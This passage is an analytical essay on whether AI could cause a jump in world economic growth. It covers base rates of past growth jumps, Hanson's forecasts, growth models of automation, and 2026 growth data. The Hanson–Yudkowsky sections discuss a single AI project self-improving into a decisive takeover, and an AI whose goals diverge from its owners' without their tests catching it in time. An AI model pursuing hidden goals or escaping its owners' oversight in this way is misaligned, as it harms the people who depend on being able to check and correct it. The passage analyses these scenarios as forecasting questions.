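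Naudé compares industry to cancer, which often requires a cell to accumulate several mutations. If a cancer needs seven mutations, it should be about 729 times as common at age 60 as at 20, because incidence rises with the sixth power of age. Researchers can check this prediction because they observe many patients of every age, but they have only one Industrial Revolution to study.

Naudé chooses 1700 as the starting date because the yearly figures for world product best fit a power law above that year's level. He presents the date as a result of assuming six steps, but the calculation doesn't use the number of steps. Maddison estimated world product for only a few early dates, including 1700, so the result may partly reflect how the data are spaced.

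The timing of farming and industry is a problem for the hard-steps explanation, which could otherwise be right even if nobody can count the steps. If each was a hard step with fixed odds, their dates should be scattered at random over two million years. The chance of their falling within 12,000 years of each other would be about 1%, or 8% if we count only the roughly 300,000 years of our own species. Farming more likely made industry easier by supporting more people and more specialists.

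Farming itself does not seem to have been a hard step, since many regions took it up independently once the climate had changed. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) similarly suggests, on Carter's original question, that humans may have appeared late because the Earth was unsuitable for them until then, rather than because evolution needed so much luck.

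If the next increase does depend on several hard steps, it could be very far away. Each completed step would make the increase more likely without noticeably raising incomes, so progress would not show up in the growth rate. Of the explanations, this one offers the least hope of forecasting the date.

### Strict tests and poor data

Such increases may seem rare partly because Hanson counts only very large ones. In the Fox Business interview, he describes transitions after which the economy doubled at least 50 times faster. If an increase only had to double the growth rate to count, Maddison's averages would show four in the past five centuries or so, starting around 1500, 1820, 1870 and 1950, although the last has partly faded.

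The list also depends on what one assumes about normal growth. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 a year, growth falls from 2% to 1% by the time productivity reaches 200. Occasionally the yearly amount increases. Philippon finds one such break in the United States in the past 130 years, around 1930, after the large-scale adoption of electricity. He finds two in British income per person between 1600 and 1914, in the second half of the seventeenth century and around 1830.

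*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that the data favour this model over exponential growth, even when the analysis starts by assuming that the model is unlikely. If that is right, electricity was a rare and important change, although it fails Hanson's test. If productivity had doubled since the last break, a new technology could double the yearly gain and only return the growth rate to what it was just after that break.

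For earlier periods, the data are too poor to show moderate accelerations. Suppose growth in the farming era had risen by a third in AD 1 and stayed at that rate for 1,500 years. World population in 1500 would have been about 46% higher, which is less than the error of plus or minus 75% that Roodman allows in the figure for AD 1. The list could therefore be missing an increase that lasted longer than the farming economy's doubling time.

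The gap between farming growth and modern growth is far too large to be a product of poor data, though poor data could hide smaller increases. Hanson's short list is therefore better evidence that fiftyfold increases in the growth rate are rare than that doublings or triplings are. Someone who trusts none of the detailed mechanisms might prefer what Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* calls an ignorance perspective. This view holds that growth has risen considerably before, for reasons economists still dispute, so a further rise deserves some probability.

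### What the three cases might share

Hanson thinks each increase may have come from a new way of accumulating and spreading knowledge. Foragers used culture to accumulate ways of living in more environments, farmers accumulated useful plants and animals, and industrial societies used networks of specialists to accumulate and spread knowledge.

Yudkowsky distinguishes ordinary innovations from those that change the process of innovation itself, such as sex in biological evolution, or writing and science among humans. Hanson replied that if these were the main causes of faster growth, growth should have risen most when they appeared. Writing did arrive in the farming era, but few people could write, and what they wrote was not much use to farmers. Scientific thinking appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution.

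Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant the connection to be so direct. He argued that an ordinary innovation can have a huge effect if it makes many others possible, and he thought farming mattered mainly because it supported perhaps a hundred times as many people, some of whom could specialise. He also doubted that growth in output or population is a good measure of how fast knowledge improves, since a better weapon may not increase the population. These points are reasonable, but they make his theory very hard to test against the historical record.

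A new way of spreading knowledge is not enough to raise the growth rate. In Kremer's figures, population growth was no faster in the two thousand years after 3000 BC, when writing was spreading, than in the thousand years before. The internet has not produced a lasting increase in world growth either. Printing may have contributed to industrialization, but it came three centuries earlier. With so many innovations to choose from, it is easy to pick out the ones that happened near a jump in growth.

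The three cases also differ in how the new way of life spread. In a conversation summarised by Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson says that early humans gained a decisive advantage because other species could neither copy their innovations nor trade with them. Other groups could copy the first farmers and the first industrial societies fairly quickly, so the innovators' advantage was large but not decisive.

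If growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve, as Baumol argued, then a large increase requires removing that obstacle, and this may be another feature the three cases share. Farming let people produce food that foragers could only find, and coal made industrial economies much less dependent on land. Nobody knows enough to say what the obstacle was for the first humans. Hanson thinks the main obstacle today is human time and attention, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

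## What the rarity implies for a single new factor

People have made millions of innovations, but at most three sudden, lasting rises in world growth have followed. A new technology is one more innovation, so it probably won't cause such a rise.

Nobody disputes the argument's first premise, that there have been many innovations, although they can't be counted. The second premise, that growth has jumped only a few times, is contested. If growth instead accelerated continuously, no innovation has ever caused a jump. That would strengthen the case against a single new factor causing one, but it would give no reason to expect slow growth. The argument depends most on the third premise, which treats the new technology as a random draw from all innovations. This is reasonable only if we know nothing else about the technology.

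People use the rarity of past jumps in world growth to argue against three different claims: that growth will jump again, that one innovation will cause the jump, and that the jump will happen inside one project, such as a company or a single machine. Hanson expects another jump and thinks it very unlikely to happen inside one project, but his writings are inconsistent on whether one innovation will cause it.

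### One technology or many

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson worked out what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow very fast. In his model, investors require a yearly return of about 3% plus the growth rate of consumption per person. That rate was about 2% in 1995, so the worst project that still got funded had to return about 5% a year. For the economy to double every two years, the worst project would have to return about 36%.

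Growth also depends on how much people reinvest. Let σ be the share of capital that goes into making more capital, divided by the share of the gains that investors keep. Hanson's equations then imply that consumption per person grows at

(3% × σ − n) / (1 − σ),

where n is population growth. With n at 1.4%, growth is 2% when σ is 0.68, Hanson's estimate for 1995. It is 13% when σ is 0.9 and 37% when σ is 0.96. By his estimates σ had risen from 0.13 in 1750, and at that pace it would reach 1 about 140 years after 1995. Hanson therefore thought that the combined effect of all new technologies might bring very fast growth in roughly a century and a half.

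Hanson doubted that one technology could cause such an increase sooner. If an invention makes a few kinds of project hugely profitable, rivals rush to start them early and use up most of the extra profit. Other inputs also become bottlenecks. Even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, consumers would still pay for delivery, which he said was most of the price. A technology would have to improve almost every form of capital at once, and Hanson found it "hard to see how any single new technology could do this".

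Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson attributed farming to one exceedingly rare innovation and industry to another. In *AI Risk Again* (2023), he again wrote that each of the three past revolutions was likely the result of "a single underlying innovation".

These statements are easier to reconcile if an underlying innovation can be as broad as networks of specialists, which he guesses was the innovation behind industry. Machines that can do most human work might also meet the 1998 test, because labour goes into almost everything. But the word "single" means less as the definition gets broader. Farming needed better crops, settled life and property rights, and no one machine explains much of industrial growth. The record supports one cause per jump only if a whole way of producing or sharing knowledge counts as one cause.

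### How the base rate depends on the clock

Another jump in the next century looks much more likely if we measure the time between past jumps in doublings of the economy rather than in years. Three jumps in two million years is one every 670,000 years, which makes another in the next century look almost impossible. But Hanson counts only 26 doublings by 2008 (nine under foraging, seven under farming and ten under industry), with two jumps along the way. If the economy doubles every 15 years, it will double another 6.7 times in a century.

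The table assumes that jumps occur at random, at a constant rate per unit of whatever the clock measures. The births row uses the Population Reference Bureau's estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born, and assumes births continue at today's rate of roughly 130 million a year.

| Clock | Jumps so far | Amount so far | Amount in the next century | Chance of a jump in the next century |
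|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since the first humans | 3 | 20,000 centuries | 1 century | 0.015% |
| Years since 10,000 BC | 2 | 120 centuries | 1 century | 1.7% |
| Human births | 2 | 117 billion | 13 billion | 20% |
| Doublings, at 25 years each | 2 | 26 | 4 | 26% |
| Doublings, at 15 years each | 2 | 26 | 6.7 | 40% |

Counting years since the first humans is the hardest choice to defend. It gives a century with a few thousand people the same chance of a breakthrough as a century with eight billion, and it makes the short time between the start of farming and the start of industry a remarkable coincidence. Starting in 10,000 BC avoids the coincidence but overstates how often growth jumps, because the count begins just before a jump.

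Births are a better measure if new ideas come from people. About 9 billion people were born before farming and about 90 billion between farming and industry. These numbers are uneven, but not surprisingly so for a random process. Doublings of the world economy fit best, with nine before farming, seven between farming and industry, and ten or eleven since. But counting doublings relies on uncertain population figures for the foraging era and on Hanson's division of history into modes. It also implies a lower chance of another sustained increase in growth in any given period if the economy doubles every 25 years, as it has recently, than if it doubles every 15 years, which is Hanson's figure.

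Even if doublings are the right way to measure time, two events are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. When two events have occurred, the usual 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the 40% in the last row could be anything from 6% to 84%. The estimate would also change if smaller increases counted as jumps. Counting Philippon's three increases since about 1650, for example, would give a rate of nearly one a century, though all three were far smaller than Hanson's.

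Coefficient Giving argues that 120 years of steady growth in rich countries is too little evidence to rule out another increase. Measuring time in doublings of the economy supports this. At Hanson's pace, 120 years is eight doublings, and at a rate of two jumps per 26 doublings, there is a 54% chance of seeing no jump in that time.

The chance of a jump is smallest when counted per innovation. The United States alone has granted more than 12 million patents. If that were the number of inventions in all of history, and two of them had caused jumps, the chance for any one invention would be 1 in 6 million. The chance of a jump within a century could still be 40%, just as a lottery can have a winner most weeks although almost every ticket loses. The rarity of jumps is therefore good evidence that a technology picked at random won't cause one, but weak evidence that no technology will.

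A technology that people seriously propose as the next cause is more likely to raise growth than one picked at random, so we should compare it with other major technologies. In 2005 the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 general purpose technologies, inventions that spread through most of the economy, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. If we generously credit domestication with the jump to farming and steam with the jump to industry, 2 of the 24 caused a jump, or 1 in 12. The economists made the list with hindsight, so the true rate for a promising new technology is probably lower.

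The choice of comparison group matters more than most of the evidence people argue about. Suppose a new technology has a feature that is ten times as common among technologies that cause a jump in growth as among those that don't. Learning this would raise the chance of a jump to 48% if the comparison group gave a starting chance of 1 in 12, but only to 1 in 600,000 if it gave 1 in 6 million.

### Hanson's forecasts

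Hanson assumes that the next growth mode will resemble earlier ones in how much faster it is than the mode before it and in how much the economy grows before it arrives. Each past transition then gives one estimate of when the next mode will begin and one estimate of its doubling time.

| Source | Date of the next transition | Next doubling time | Length of the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, June 1998 | Within 50 years or so | One month to four years | Not stated |
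| Hanson, May 2000, sum of four exponentials | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 | 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years | Not stated |
| Hanson, May 2000, preferred fit | 1976, 1996 or 2072 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | About six years |
| IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | Already overdue, or around 2075 | A week to a month | About five years |
| Hanson, 2023 | Within the next few centuries | A few months or less | Roughly a decade |

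The first row comes from a message by Hanson. In an essay about investment dated four days earlier, he had put fast growth a century and a half away. In the essay he reasoned from a theory of saving, while in the message he extended a pattern in the data, so the difference between the two forecasts gives some idea of how much the method matters.

In the scenario from 2000, the economy first departs noticeably from its normal growth in 2041, a year Hanson chose only as an illustration. By 2047 it has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

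The 2008 article's doubling time of a week to a month doesn't follow from the figures given with it. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months. A week to a month fits the 6.3-year doubling time in his preferred model, a rate that growth has never approached. Starting from the recent doubling time of 25 years gives five weeks to five months, which is closer to what he wrote in 2023.

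A transition of a decade is also near the slow end of what the past cases suggest. In Hanson's preferred fit, most of the switch to farming took about 2,400 years, or 1% of the foragers' doubling time, and the switch to industry took about 430 years, or 47% of the farmers' doubling time. If the economy now doubles every 15 years, the same shares give transitions of two months and seven years. If it doubles every 25 years, they give three months and twelve years. Two months would be too short to notice and fix problems with AI systems, though Hanson argued in 2023 that a decade is plenty.

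Hanson has always treated the pattern as weak evidence. During the 2008 debate he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would *not* continue roughly as before. He concedes in his paper that the economy may be so close to fundamental limits that no faster mode exists. He also softened the paper's wording in 2000. In the May version he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, but in the later version that Cold Takes quotes he wrote "could see". In the abstract of the December version he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode.

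If his account is right, a small part of the economy should already be growing at the future rate. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, describes a paper by economists at the University of Virginia, the AI company Anthropic and the Bank of Canada that finds the American AI economy is growing by 2,000% a year, though this is hard to see in national output. At that rate it doubles about every 2.7 months, which is within the range Hanson gave in 2023. The match is only suggestive, because most things that grow this fast while small slow down before they can change the total.

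### The debate with Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about the third claim, usually called local takeoff or "foom", that one AI system or project will improve itself so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world economy. In their 2008 exchange, Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

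Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which wants money to build tools that improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The potential payoff is so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify investing, so Hanson asked what could convince an investor that UberTool had that chance. Engelbart's team had come closest to carrying out such a plan, but it did not displace anyone.

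Yudkowsky answered that the project would have to be an innovation on the scale of animal or human brains. He argued that almost no earlier process of improvement had changed its own mechanism. The human brain did not redesign the evolution that produced it, and science has hardly changed the brain. An AI that redesigned itself would use each improvement to find the next.

He used three ideas to explain how such a process could take off: cascades, in which one development makes others possible; cycles, in which the chain of developments repeats; and insights, pieces of abstract knowledge that solve many problems. Whether the cycle dies out or explodes depends on a threshold, as in a nuclear chain reaction in uranium. If each split atom causes 0.99 further splits on average, the reaction falls to 0.004% of its starting size after a thousand rounds, while at 1.01 it grows about 21,000-fold.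 If no earlier process has fed back on itself in this way, growth records can't show which side of the threshold a future AI would be on.

Hanson objected that being able to rewrite yourself doesn't mean knowing how to do it well. He also argued that the best competitor pulls further ahead of the rest when success depends on a few crucial design choices and when early wins make later ones easier. The lead is smaller when competitors can copy each other, share standards or need each other's supplies. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but Hanson thought later gains had been more evenly spread, mainly because information had become easier to copy. He expected the same to apply to AI.

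### Which past cases are comparable

Forecasting from the record of similar past cases is called taking the outside view, and Yudkowsky accepted it for familiar problems. For example, people underestimate how long a project will take, so they do better to ask how long similar projects took. He thought calculation was better where every part is precisely predictable, as with the path of a moon rocket. For something new, he recommended the "weak inside view", which means working out what causes what and drawing rough conclusions only where the evidence strongly favors one side.

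His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Human engineers produced that trend, so if minds running a million times faster replaced them, progress should speed up, though nobody could say by how much. He thought it was a mistake to extend a trend past a change in its cause.

Yudkowsky made the same complaint about Hanson's forecast of the next doubling time. If the next big innovation were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe that the economy would double every seven years. If it were a self-improving AI, he expected growth much faster than a doubling every month. A forecast of one month for both must be badly wrong about at least one of them. Hanson replied that his forecast was for whatever innovation comes next, without assuming which. That is a reasonable starting point for someone who doesn't know the cause, but it becomes less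 useful as they learn more about a particular candidate.

Hanson also argued that no one can reason without categories, because no two events are the same and a forecaster has to decide which features matter. He took his categories from economists who had spent decades studying innovation and growth, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his own, which few others had tested. Yudkowsky answered that to use one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He would compare AI only with the beginning of life, and only to show how large the change could be, since an observer who had seen only the universe before the first self-copying molecule would have had no reason to expect an animal like a squirrel.

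Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's view, that changes in the process of improvement matter most, against five dramatic events in the fossil record between 3.8 billion and 600 million years ago. Hanson thought the theory ranked innovations such as cells and sex second in importance. Perhaps two of the five events matched innovations of that rank, and none matched those it ranked first. Yudkowsky again replied that population size is a poor measure of better design, since wolves that hunt 20% better but use 10% more energy can replace other wolves and leave fewer wolves overall.

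Yudkowsky is right that the choice of category settles much of the argument in advance. But his category has only one member, which isn't enough to estimate a rate. His theory can show that a local takeoff is possible, but to put its chance above 10% he needs evidence about how AI systems improve, which the history of economic growth can't provide.

In 2011 the two debated in person, at the trading firm Jane Street, whether the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Afterwards, Hanson thought the main issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights about thinking are. If there are a few big ones, one team could pull ahead, but if there are thousands of small ones, teams that share their results should win.

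Hanson developed this point in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview. Suppose human-level AI is on average two centuries away. If it depends on one unpredictable breakthrough, it has a half-percent chance of arriving each year, including next year. If it takes many small advances, it will arrive close to the expected date, and people will see it coming. Hanson thought many small advances more likely, because most innovation consists of small steps and the most cited papers receive only a small fraction of all citations. He guessed that human-level AI was at least a century away.

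This evidence is about typical innovations, and Hanson's three jumps are exceptions. The evidence makes a single decisive insight unlikely, but doesn't show how unlikely. Hanson also based his date on the judgement that the AI boom of the time looked no different from earlier ones.

### The exchange of 2023

Hanson restated his position in 2023, when chatbots such as ChatGPT had alarmed many people. He still expected a transition to much faster growth, most likely because of AI, and thought an even faster mode might follow within a year or two. But he thought foom required several unlikely things. One small project would have to find an extremely powerful innovation and stop others from using it. Its system would have to manage its own enormous internal organisation and pursue its own goals. For this to end in catastrophe, those goals would also have to come into conflict with the owners'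 interests without the owners' tests revealing it in time. He wrote that large parts of the existing world had grown together in the past revolutions.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), a reply on the forum LessWrong, questions what justifies extending the trend. Its example is whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth. Past economic transitions took centuries and the explosion would take minutes, but nobody would count that as evidence about the answer. We know the trend is irrelevant only because we already understand what bombs do. The post concludes that such judgments depend on causal reasoning, and that the outside view helps mainly to correct known biases, such as optimism about deadlines.

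Hanson replied in the comments that his critic called his use of historical rates arbitrary but offered no other way to estimate them. He argued that uncertainty can't justify several unlikely assumptions at once. He also objected to using the AI's great intelligence to explain a takeover. The AI would have that advantage only after outgrowing the other systems, he said, so its intelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth. The critic responded that an AI able to plan how to reshape the world probably doesn't need a complicated design, and saw no reason for the path to the first one to be long. Another participant pointed out that companies often don't know what a model can do until well after training it.

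The bomb example shows that no trend applies to every question, which Hanson doesn't deny. It is a weaker objection to his growth forecast, because a new way of producing things resembles farming or industry more than a bomb does. His critics have a better case on foom, since the world's growth rate is weak evidence of how that growth is divided among projects. They still need to answer his objection about early growth, though, and the one about hidden abilities depends on how well companies test their systems.

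### Small beginnings

Other readers disputed Hanson's claim that large parts of the world had grown together. Humans began as perhaps a few thousand individuals in Africa, and the other human species have died out, leaving only some of their genes. Farming in the Fertile Crescent began among perhaps 100,000 to a million people, and few foragers remain. Industry began among a few million people in Britain.

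The objection is strongest for the first humans, and Hanson himself agrees that their advantage over other species was decisive. It is partly right for farming. Migrants largely replaced foragers in Europe, but people in at least seven regions began farming independently. The objection is weak for industry, since most people today descend from those who adopted industrial methods, not from the British who started them.

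Replacement was also faster than it sounds by Hanson's standard, which compares the length of a transition with the doubling time before it. Farming took about 3,000 years to spread across Europe, or 1.3% of the foragers' doubling time. The same share of today's 15-year doubling time is about ten weeks. Industrial methods took about 150 years to reach every continent, which corresponds to two and a half years today. If we can use past transitions to estimate how suddenly growth will rise, we can equally use them to estimate how suddenly one group could overtake another.

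But even the smallest of these groups contained many families or firms that competed with and copied each other, so none resembled a single project that keeps its methods secret. Britain tried to keep its lead by banning the emigration of skilled workers until 1824 and the export of much of its machinery until 1843, but it failed. In 1789 Samuel Slater left for the United States having memorized the design of a spinning mill, and within a few years he was running one in Rhode Island. An AI project would have to keep its secrets better than Britain did, though perhaps only for months instead of decades.

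## Whether artificial intelligence could be the next such factor

Most inventions improve a small part of the economy, but nearly every part uses labour. Two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, and Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that much of the remaining third pays for labour indirectly, since company profits largely reflect earlier work by entrepreneurs. By Hulten's theorem, making all workers 1% more productive raises output by about 0.67%, or 13 times as much as the same improvement in a sector with 5% of sales.

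Artificial intelligence (AI) might replace workers altogether. The economist Anton Korinek, interviewed on the podcast Clearer Thinking, compares this with the Industrial Revolution, which he says made the economy depend mainly on labour rather than land. The research institute Epoch AI says past machines took over particular tasks within industries, whereas artificial general intelligence, as it defines the term, could replace people in all work, including physical work. The case for a jump in growth depends on AI of that kind, rather than on programs that help people with tasks such as writing letters.

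Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries without setting off such a jump, but Hanson offers a reason that could change. He pictures tasks as a landscape partly under water, with the tasks machines do best submerged and the tasks people do best on high ground. Each improvement in machines raises the water, which floods a few tasks and makes the remaining human ones more valuable. Cars in the 1920s, for example, raised the pay of machinists and designers and lowered that of saddle makers. But if a great many human tasks lie at about the same height, a small further rise floods them all at once. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* builds a growth model on this idea, in which wages first rise with computer productivity and can later fall.

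In Hanson's account, as in Hansen and Prescott's model of industry, steady progress leads to an abrupt change in growth. But Hanson expected machines to master many tasks at about the same time, mainly because he thought the first human-level machines would be copies of human brains, which would be about as good as people at most things. Today's AI systems are much more uneven. They are strongest at work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, so they may master one group of tasks at a time.

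### From output to workers to ideas

Higher output used to lead to more people and so to more ideas, but this stopped when richer parents began having fewer children. If machines could do all work, their owners could again turn output into more workers by building more machines. Suppose a machine costs as much as it produces in *c* years, owners reinvest a share *s* of what their machines produce, and a share *d* of the machines wears out each year. The number of machines then grows at *s*/*c* − *d* a year. The table uses *s* = 25% and *d* = 10%.

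| Cost of a machine, in years of its own output | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| 1 | 15% | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 40% | 2 years |
| 0.25 | 90% | 13 months |

Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee fast growth, because if the machines were expensive, the economy would grow no faster than it does now. But the growth in the table doesn't need new ideas, and it doesn't fade as growth from ordinary investment does. A second tractor adds little on a farm with one driver, whereas a machine that can do all work also supplies the labour. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review many such models and conclude that fully automating production would have dramatic effects even without automated research.

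Hanson gives three reasons to expect the faster growth rates in the table. Firms can build machine workers much more quickly than people can raise and educate children, which he thinks could by itself double or quadruple growth. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so *c* would keep falling. As the economy sped up, more people would use and study computers, so computers would improve even faster. He guessed that the first machine might cost many billions of dollars and the millionth copy a few thousand.

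New ideas could make growth accelerate, whereas machines alone would only raise it to a higher steady rate. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could create a loop in which more ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more ideas. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) contrasts this with the older loop through population. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu showed that such acceleration follows from standard models of research and growth. In those models, doubling labour, capital and ideas together more than doubles output. Growth stays moderate only because nobody can multiply labour by reinvesting output. Once that becomes possible, the same equations generally give explosive growth.

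In a simple model, let *f* be the share of production that depends on inputs that people cannot increase, and let *r* be the percentage by which technology eventually improves after a lasting 1% increase in research effort. If people increase every other input by 1%, including research, output rises by (1 − *f*)% directly and by *r*% through better technology. When *r* is larger than *f*, output rises by more than 1%, so there is more to reinvest for each machine and growth speeds up.

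Bloom and colleagues' work on American research implies an *r* of about 0.32. Labour alone makes *f* about 0.67 today, which is more than *r*, so growth doesn't accelerate. If machines replaced labour, and only land and raw materials remained fixed, *f* might be 0.1. Growth would then accelerate, even if ideas kept getting harder to find at the same rate. In Kremer's model of the farming economy, land's share is a third, so the same *r* would be slightly too low for growth to accelerate.

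### Feedback between fields of research

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the argument to an economy with several fields of research, where progress in one helps research in others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. In their model, growth becomes explosive when this feedback between fields and the feedback from higher output to more research spending are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

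In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) state the condition exactly. They use a matrix of the effects that fields have on each other and on themselves. Each entry is the percentage by which the yearly addition to one field rises when the level of the field affecting it rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1.

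Suppose that a 1% improvement in either software or chip technology raises the yearly addition to that field by 0.6% and the yearly addition to the other by 0.5%. Software's growth would slow if only software improved, because its yearly additions would shrink relative to its level. But when both fields improve by 1%, each yearly addition rises by 1.1%. The largest eigenvalue is 1.1, so growth in both fields accelerates, although neither could have kept accelerating alone.

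Davidson and his co-authors calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research, with only 5% automation in other fields, led to infinite growth within six years. Since real growth can't be infinite, the result means growth would keep speeding up until something outside the model stopped it. The simulation also assumes full automation of software research, which may be the hardest part.

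The research organisation Forethought puts the odds that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates are judgements based on work by two of the same economists. They also concern only AI progress, which is easier to accelerate than world output because AI is a much smaller part of the economy.

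### Objections to the models

Some tasks may stay with people, either because machines can't do them or because customers want a person. Baumol's cost disease would then shift spending towards those tasks. Suppose the tasks that now account for 90% of spending become free and workers move into the rest. Output rises tenfold if buyers need all tasks in fixed proportions, and a hundredfold if they can partly substitute between tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If the free tasks now account for only half of spending, output rises twofold in the first case and fourfold in the second.

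A hundredfold rise is between six and seven doublings, almost as many as in the whole farming era. A few tasks that resist automation therefore needn't prevent what looks like a new growth mode, but many such tasks would limit the result to a big boom. Davidson and his co-authors find that their result holds despite bottlenecks as long as automation keeps reaching new tasks fast enough. That answers the objection within their model, but the dispute is over whether the last tasks would in fact be automated quickly.

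Physical limits are a fairly weak objection, because they leave room for much more growth. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth receives about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use rose in step with output, it could double 13 times before using all of that light, which is more doublings than Hanson counts in any human growth mode. At 30% growth a year, those 13 doublings would take about 35 years. The speed at which people can open mines and build power stations is likely to limit growth much sooner than the total supply of energy.

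Adoption could also be slow. Countries have taken 45 years on average to adopt a major technology, and Cunningham and his co-authors report that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Those who expect a jump in growth reply that firms can copy software almost instantly, and that slow adopters will lose customers to fast ones. Their argument is more persuasive for office work than for hospitals or building sites, where AI would need robotic bodies, permits and the trust of the people around it.

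A more technical complaint is that the models' results depend on parameters having exact values. Machine workers give constant growth only if doubling the machines exactly doubles output, but falling slightly short of that makes little difference. If fixed inputs have a 5% share, the rate at which owners add machines falls by only 29% while the number of machines grows a thousandfold. Accelerating growth requires only that *r* be larger than *f*. In models where research feeds on itself, steady exponential growth is more sensitive to exact values, since the loop must have a strength of exactly 1.

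But the strength of a feedback loop can change. If AI helps with only some kinds of research, advances in those soon stop mattering and the others limit overall progress. Software that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and his co-authors therefore expect growth spurts in AI, which could meet the condition for acceleration for a while and then stop meeting it.

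*r* already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so that difficulty doesn't refute the argument by itself. But researchers estimated *r* from human scientists who had enough laboratories for their number. A million machine researchers sharing the same few laboratories would probably achieve much less. *Explosive growth from AI automation* also concedes that if laws and institutions matter more for growth than the number of workers, we should be less confident that adding workers would make growth explode.

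### World and American growth in late 2026

World growth shows no sign of a jump. Nukta's *Middle East war offsets AI gains as IMF sees slower global growth* (2026) reports that in July the International Monetary Fund expected world output to grow 3.0% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, down from an average of 3.5% in 2024 and 2025. At 3.0% a year, output doubles every 23 years. According to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026), demand for AI is helping the countries that supply the technology, while war is hurting those that import energy. AI may therefore have kept growth from falling further, but its effect is still small enough for a war to offset.

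American growth has been faster but erratic. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth in the third quarter at an annual rate of 3.4%, up from 2.2% in the second. The estimate rose to 4.3% four weeks later, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). Growth had also reached 4% in the second quarter of 2025 but fell to 0.2% by the fourth. Even if the latest pace lasted, it would raise world growth by little more than half a percentage point, since the United States produces about a quarter of world output.

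Much of the recent growth comes from building AI rather than using it. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) gives annual growth rates of 37.4% for investment in information-processing equipment, 9.6% for software and 7.5% for research and development. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not the centre ever proves useful, as building railways did.

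Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, writes that data centres displaced home building, which fell at a 3.3% rate, and that imports of chips and other AI goods held growth down. High mortgage rates, which Boston 25 News blames, are another plausible cause of the housing decline. Consumer spending meanwhile grew at a 3.8% rate, so AI was not the only source of growth.

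Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives in a 2026 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is a little under half a percentage point a year, similar to steam's peak contribution to British growth.

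National accounts may miss some of the benefits of artificial intelligence. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots, and estimated that chatbots are worth substantially more to users than the companies earn in revenue. DeLong's allowance for new goods deals with the same problem in older data. But even a generous allowance would not raise growth of 3% a year enough to resemble a new growth mode.

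### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The effects of AI might appear first in AI research. Cunningham and his co-authors ask whether progress there could keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power from outside. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and trace how a single improvement in AI would affect AI research and, in turn, AI ability.

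If AI developers make their algorithms 1% more efficient, the index rises by about 0.065 points. If algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, another 1% improvement requires about 1% more effort. For each improvement to lead to another of the same size, a one-point rise in the index must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. If it raises effort by more than that, each improvement leads to a larger one.

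The estimate of how much AI helps comes from Anthropic, whose engineers said in April 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. In early 2025, the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. By April 2026 or soon after, the company's best publicly available model was about 16 points ahead of the one it sold in early 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

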